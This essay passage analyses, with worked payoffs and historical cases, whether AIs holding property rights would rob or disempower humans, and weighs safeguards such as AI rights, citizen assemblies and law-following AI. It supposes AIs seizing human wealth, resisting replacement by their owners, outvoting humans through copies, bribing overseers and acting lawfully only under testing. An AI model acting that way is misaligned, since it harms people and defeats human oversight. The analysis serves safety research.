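An exception allowing theft from humans would take only a few words to state, like Grace's imagined law permitting theft from Lebanese people, so AIs would need some reason other than complexity to reject it.

A hypothetical example shows how strong that reason would have to be. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth then grows by s/(1 − s), or about 11 percent if humans own 10 percent. An AI whose property was safe before should refuse if it thinks the seizure would give it more than a 10 percent chance of later losing everything. The break-even risk is 10 percent rather than 11 because the AI would also lose its share of the seized wealth.

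The last column of the table applies to an AI that is certain to be robbed in its turn once it becomes obsolete, and that values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. Such an AI should refuse to join if it expects to be obsolete sooner than the number of years shown.

| Humans' share of wealth | Gain to each AI | Risk of total loss that cancels the gain | Years until obsolescence that cancel the gain |
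|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 11% | 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 66 |

On these figures, humans would be safer as their share of wealth shrank, because even a slight risk would outweigh what AI agents could gain by seizing it. One percent of a vast economy could still support every human comfortably.

The calculation leaves out the chance that an AI would share in later plunder. If plunder destroyed nothing and every AI were equally likely to end up on the winning side, the average AI would still gain, because AIs as a group would have taken everything the humans owned. The fear of being robbed next therefore deters AIs only if they dislike risk or if further plunder wastes wealth, for example through fighting or lost investment. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, AIs as a group lose by robbing them if the waste exceeds that 1 percent.

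It also assumes that all AIs share what is taken. A gang of AIs that owned 2 percent of the world's wealth and took the humans' 1 percent for itself would be 50 percent richer. Filan worried that each AI might have a small chance, perhaps 0.5 percent, of trying something like this. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent. The others would gain nothing from the theft and might stop it. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that AIs with property rights would police one another, because they would want protection from each other as well as from humans. But AIs that had voted to share the humans' property among themselves would not have that reason to intervene.

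Grace and Assadi disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the size of the risk, though both pairs could accept all this arithmetic. If AIs can verify that none of them would ever rob another AI, the risk may be close to zero, and then even a gain of 0.1 percent would be worth taking.

### Would the plunder stop with humans?

The size of that risk depends partly on how the other AIs interpret the first plunder. Every AI that expects to become obsolete would have reason to worry if AIs robbed humans for doing no work, but not if they robbed them for being human. AIs would be free to choose how to word the justification, and they would presumably choose one that applied to no AI.

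Grace recognizes that a clean division between humans and AIs would weaken both reasons for hope. AIs would hardly need to conspire, because each would expect the rest to side with other AIs. Robbing humans would also look like a special case, because no other group would be an equally obvious next target.

AIs might also be able to foresee that the plunder would stop. Suppose three kinds of AI hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all power, humans hold almost none, and any group with more than half the remaining power can rob the rest. Any two kinds of AI could rob the third, but then the stronger of the two would rob the weaker. The weaker partner knows this and will refuse to join, so all three kinds are safe from one another. They could still rob the humans together, because doing so wouldn't upset the balance of power that protects them.

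The example assumes that everyone knows how much power each kind has and that the amounts never change. If new models kept arriving, and a kind with 35 percent of the power might have only 15 percent a year later, no AI could be sure of surviving. Rapid progress might therefore make humans safer, as long as it never gave one AI more than half the power.

Grace recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs. Humans might be better off in a world with many kinds of robots, beings that are part human and part machine, and trade and friendship between humans and AIs. Grace thinks giving the two groups separate laws would be a terrible mistake. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post than the one about retirees, Hanson similarly recommends letting humans and robots live intermingled and keeping the peace between them with the same institutions that keep it within each group.

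If the line between humans and AIs were blurred, an exception that let AIs take human property would at least be harder to write. Filan would count a digital copy of a person's brain as human, though it would run on the same kind of hardware as an AI. AIs would have to decide whether to rob such copies, and what to do about companies that humans and AIs owned together. An AI that had lent money against human homes would also lose money if other AIs seized those homes, unless they compensated it.

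But a society determined to divide people into groups can usually find a way, as the American South did with its "one drop" rule, which classed anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. AIs could likewise decide to rob anyone with a human mother. Business ties between humans and AIs might do more to prevent this than the existence of beings who are part human and part AI, since an AI with human debtors and business partners has something to lose wherever the line is drawn.

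### What conquerors took and what they left

Some writers on AI risk, notably Daniel Kokotajlo, point to the many times that technologically advanced societies have killed weaker peoples and taken what they had. Assadi told Filan that conquerors seldom took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. Assadi also told a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

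In these examples, the people who kept their property were useful to their rulers. Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. Humans who did no work would have no such services to offer AI agents, so the examples are less reassuring than they look.

Assadi accepts that total expropriation was probably rational for the British colonizers of Tasmania. The Tasmanians had been isolated for thousands of years, had very simple technology, and had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi attributes this outcome to the enormous gap in power and to the two peoples never having shared a legal system. A superintelligent AI might have at least as large an advantage over humans, so on this account humans' safety would depend on having shared a legal system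 with AIs beforehand.

The Cherokee case tests that hope, because the Cherokees were closer to the American legal system than the Tasmanians were to the British one. They had treaties with the federal government and had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and argues that the policy was irrational because it led other tribes to distrust American promises and made later wars costlier.

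That may be right, but it didn't save the Cherokees. White Americans went on buying land, lending money and building factories, apparently without fearing that their own property would be taken next, which isn't what Assadi's theory would predict. Like the farmer with the hen, they applied one rule to themselves and another to people they regarded as outsiders.

Even the policy that Assadi considers rational would have taken most of the Cherokees' land. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to replace hunting with modern farming, which by Assadi's estimate needed perhaps a tenth as much land. The government would then acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale." Assadi doesn't claim that this was just. But if it is a model of how a powerful and rational society treats a weaker one, humans could stay inside the property system and still lose nine-tenths of what they own.

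Assadi expects the future to include wars and revolutions in which some people lose property. Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at around 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough guesses, and they don't cover outcomes in which humans merely become poor.

### A tax that names nobody

AIs could make humans poor without making any exception to the property rules. Suppose a retired teacher owns an apartment that would hold several hundred racks of computers, and an AI would pay $100,000 a year for the space. A new law taxes every owner, human or AI, at 80 percent of what their space could earn. An AI can pay the $80,000 out of what its computers produce. The teacher, whose pension is $50,000 a year, must sell. Buyers will subtract the future tax from what they offer, so if they expect a return of 5 percent a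 year, the price falls from $2 million to $400,000.

The tax would reduce the value of AIs' land by the same proportion. But it would hurt humans more if land made up a larger share of their wealth and the revenue went to things only AIs used, such as power stations for data centers. In the invented economy below, total wealth is 100, and land makes up 90 percent of humans' wealth and 10 percent of AIs'.

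| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before the tax | 1.00 | 99.00 |
| Land included in that wealth | 0.90 | 9.90 |
| Loss from the tax | 0.72 | 7.92 |
| Benefit from spending the revenue | 0 | 8.64 |
| Wealth after the tax | 0.28 | 99.72 |

Plunder would have brought the AIs 1.00, and the tax brings them 0.72. The tax sets no precedent for robbing a minority, because everybody pays the same rate. It also wouldn't necessarily frighten investors. The Nordic countries have high taxes, and Assadi describes property rights there as extremely secure. AIs' need for secure property therefore gives humans little protection against a heavy but predictable tax.

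Some AIs would resist the tax. An AI with most of its wealth in land would lose almost as large a share as the humans, and it might fear that the next tax would fall on whatever it bought instead. Humans could also protect themselves by owning the same mix of assets as AIs, which in this example would reduce their loss from 0.72 to 0.08. But they would still need somewhere to live, and they might have to bid against AIs for the space.

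Much would depend on who could vote on the land tax. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that where a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth, a democratic majority can easily tax or expropriate that minority and share out the proceeds. While humans hold most of the votes, they can live on taxes that AIs or their owners pay. But Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters who are easy to reproduce could break the system. If every copy of an AI had a vote, AIs could run enough copies to outnumber humans at the next election, and then set the tax themselves.

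## What could protect weaker parties if complexity cost nothing?

An AI that could read and write rules without effort might still leave humans' property alone if it earned more by trading with humans than by robbing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making trade more profitable than robbery by giving AIs the same rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them.

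Today an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will want to replace it, and the courts and police will back the company. A capable AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to resist, and if it made only a limited attack, it would just provoke a stronger response. The table shows Salib and Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first.

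| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

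A right not to be deleted would give AIs something to lose. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them, with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for AIs. AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than leave AIs alone for 3,000. But if an unopposed attack produced a total of only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of it could give humans at least 3,000 and AIs at least 1,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because whatever it gives AIs comes out of humans' share. If AIs became the stronger side, rights that they granted to humans as a favor would be just as fragile.

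### Would trade keep the peace?

Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because an attack might leave no courts to enforce it. But courts could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for a single small trade, with the buyer's payoff listed first.

| What the two sides do | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
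|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a contract, both sides do better by cheating, so they don't trade. A contract lets the victim sue, so a side earns 2 by cheating and 3 by trading honestly. Either side could still attack and take 5,000, but that would end the trading, and each side would earn more than that, 5,001, from 1,667 honest trades.

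Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains. They say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the trades come quickly. If each trade is worth 90 percent as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 30. If value instead falls by 10 percent a year, the two sides need about 176 trades a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000.

Each side also has to trust the other. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, but would have got 1,000 by attacking too. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is better if the other side is more than one-sixth likely to trade. If it is worth only 5,001, each side needs to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Giving up control over AIs that humans could easily exploit would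 be convincing evidence that humans intended to trade.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could protect weaker parties without legal rights. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. It also wouldn't stop an AI's owner from lawfully emptying the AI's account.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But they also quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. People who had lent to them couldn't recover the money, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants. These wider losses didn't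 save the victims, because the Inquisition was largely independent and used the assets it seized to find more victims.

### What if human work is worth nothing?

Salib and Goldstein write that private law rights "will generate no human safety" if humans have nothing to offer. AIs might buy land or minerals from humans for a while, but this reason for peace would disappear once they had bought what they wanted, so lasting peace depends on human work.

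Salib and Goldstein think human work could remain valuable even if AIs did every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires an accountant for $300. Economists call this the accountant's comparative advantage. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

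This works only if AIs are short of something that humans don't need. Suppose an AI could earn $500 with the chips it would need to repair a server itself. It would pay a technician up to $500 for the job. But if electricity were also scarce, and the AI could earn $600 with the power needed to feed and house the technician during the job, the technician couldn't earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

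Their model also treats humanity as a single player, so it can't show what would happen to the weakest humans. AIs could trade with a million technicians and rob everyone too old or ill to work. The technicians might strike in protest, but if they didn't, the old and ill would be like the peasant whose help the elite buyers didn't need.

The proposal therefore suits a market in which humans still have something to sell and AIs are too strong for humans to control but not strong enough to win a war without heavy losses. To keep AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the new rights. For example, AIs might be required to disclose how they use their computing power and barred from improving their own abilities without human oversight. But those duties would protect humans only as long as somebody could enforce them.

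### Keeping humans hard to replace

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate its people and to avoid driving them to revolt. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens. If AIs did most of the work, fought the wars and staffed the ministries, every government could come to need its citizens less and listen to them less.

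This could happen without AIs plotting it. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a country that kept its human army might fear a neighbor that had automated its own. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI companies would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people depend on a government that no longer needed them.

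*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, humans might remain necessary for a long time, though this is little reassurance if progress continues. Another reply is that retired people do well in many democracies without working or fighting, because they vote. But an election removes a government only if officials and soldiers act on the result, and a government with automated police could ignore the result at less risk.

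Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AIs may own. Restricting ownership conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan, which relies on AIs having property to lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces wealth, the more people gain by evading it. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might also fall behind the others.

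It would be easier for humans to keep the power to approve changes to the rules than the power to approve each decision. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each and will probably approve almost everything. Rule changes are less frequent, and each one affects many decisions. Suppose the machines used by courts and police accepted a new version of the law only after an assembly of citizens, chosen by lot, had approved it. AIs that wanted an exception letting them take humans' property would then need humans to agree.

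This power would also restore a limit on complexity. If the assembly's members could read 50 pages a day and rejected anything they hadn't finished, a million-page amendment would take them 20,000 days to read. Drafters would have to write short laws even if every AI could read long ones. The members could ask an AI for a summary instead, but they would then depend on whoever controlled that AI.

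The assembly could also fail if AIs bribed or persuaded its members, or rebuilt the machines to work without its approval. It would do little to protect a minority of humans, because a majority of its members could approve an exception aimed at that minority.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a cruder source of power, a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. The threat might deter an attack by AIs, because they would suffer far more from this than humans would. But it offers little protection against gradual losses, because nobody would cripple chip production over AIs raising a land tax by two percentage points. Requiring humans to approve new rules could block such a tax increase. Humans would have to secure this power before they needed it, so it is best suited to governments and courts that they still control.

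### Machines that refuse illegal orders

An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some may refuse to help. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) fear that governments will replace these people with what they call AI henchmen, which break the law for their masters whenever they expect to get away with it. They propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and barring agents that don't meet this standard from certain government jobs.

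One of their examples concerns a prisoner who will go blind without a daily medicine. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. But that law applies only to a "person," so the prisoner couldn't sue an AI warden that did the same thing. If state law also protected the state from lawsuits, and the AI had deceived the medical staff, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. A law-following AI would have refused to forge the note.

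O'Keefe and colleagues would give AIs legal duties without necessarily giving them any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically evaluates the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds a legal analogue in Spain for this unusual status. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have something to lose so that penalties can deter them. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want to build AIs that obey the law even when no penalty threatens them, which would protect people who have nothing to trade.

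Such agents are hard to build. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, say that developers don't yet know how to make AI systems that reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. An agent might also behave lawfully during testing and break the law later.

Strict obedience could hurt weaker parties too. Suppose a city bans sleeping in cars. A police officer might leave a homeless family alone, but a machine that applied every rule would wake them each night. Some rules are tolerable only because officials rarely enforce them, and the workshop's participants discussed how automatic compliance could make such rules stricter in practice than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AIs obey the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law. They leave the exact list open and don't ask AIs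 to obey every law perfectly.

Someone also has to decide how the agents should interpret the law. An agent that follows the exact words of a consumer statute may favor a company that found a loophole, while one that follows the statute's purpose may favor the customer. The choice would apply to every case, as an AI arbitrator's instructions would.

### Who may change the law?

A law-following AI would refuse a general's unlawful order to seize a minority's farms. But if the legislature passed a valid law taking the farms, the AI would carry it out. Under Jim Crow, it would have enforced segregation even in cases where a sympathetic official would sometimes have shown mercy.

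O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen some other way. That argument is weaker if the people who suffer under a law have no vote, or if AIs can outvote humans by copying themselves. A constitution could forbid laws aimed at particular groups, as American states did when they banned special legislation, and law-following AI agents would then refuse to apply an openly discriminatory statute. But somebody would still have to identify statutes that discriminate covertly and decide who may amend the constitution.

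Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and 90 million AI voters. If amendments needed only a majority of all voters, AIs could take humans' property without a single human vote. Requiring separate majorities of humans and AIs would prevent this, however many copies of the AIs were made. But it would also preserve the legal distinction between humans and AIs that Grace wants to avoid, and it wouldn't protect a minority of humans if most other humans and most AIs voted to take that minority's property.

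Making the law impossible to change would be worse. If Americans had done this in 1850, they would have made slavery permanent. A compromise might let the legislature extend protections by an ordinary vote but require the consent of the people affected before it removed any. Legislators would then argue about which changes removed a protection, since a new right for tenants takes something from landlords.

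Law-following agents would make human approval of new rules harder to bypass. If the constitution required that approval, police machines would treat an unapproved law as invalid, and anyone who wanted to enforce it would first have to replace the machines. The proposal therefore suits police forces, armies and agencies that answer to a legislature humans can still influence. It gives humans much less protection in a society where AIs write the constitution.

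### Reasons that other people can check

A lender's software can follow its owner's instructions, break no criminal law and still treat a poor applicant unfairly for reasons nobody outside the company knows. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. It also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

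Reasons are more useful if other people can check them. Suppose lenders also had to publish their decisions with applicants' names removed, and one lender told a cleaner that an income of $38,000 was too low. A free AI adviser could search 100,000 of the lender's decisions and find 900 people with lower incomes who got the same loan. The lender would have to approve the cleaner's loan or name another difference, which the adviser could check too. If San Francisco's supervisors had had the same duty, they would have had to give Yick Wo a reason and apply it to the 80 laundries they had left alone.

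Cheaper computing helps the weaker party here, because no cleaner could compare 100,000 decisions by hand. But software can also generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that human judges, too, often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. Checking a reason against other cases helps with both problems, because even an invented reason has to fit how the lender treated everyone else.

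The lender could escape this check by drawing so many distinctions that no two applicants were alike. A law could prevent this by limiting how many facts a lender may consider. Ten yes-or-no facts divide applicants into 1,024 types. With 100,000 applicants, each type would have about 98 members on average, so the cleaner could find others whom the lender should have treated the same way. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion types, and the cleaner would probably be the only applicant of their type.

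Such a limit would impose simplicity by law, without relying on anyone's limited memory. But the lender might then ignore a fact that showed the cleaner was a safe borrower. As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's college example, the lender would then have more reason to use the cleaner's neighborhood as a clue. Some discrimination laws address this by comparing outcomes between groups. If a lender approved 70 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent of equally reliable applicants from another, it might have to justify the difference even if it had never considered anyone's group.

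These duties suit lenders, agencies and courts that apply human law and are overseen by somebody they don't control. If AIs owned the bank, ran the courts and decided which reasons were acceptable, the bank could truthfully tell the cleaner that it didn't lend to humans, and could apply that rule to every human who asked for a loan.
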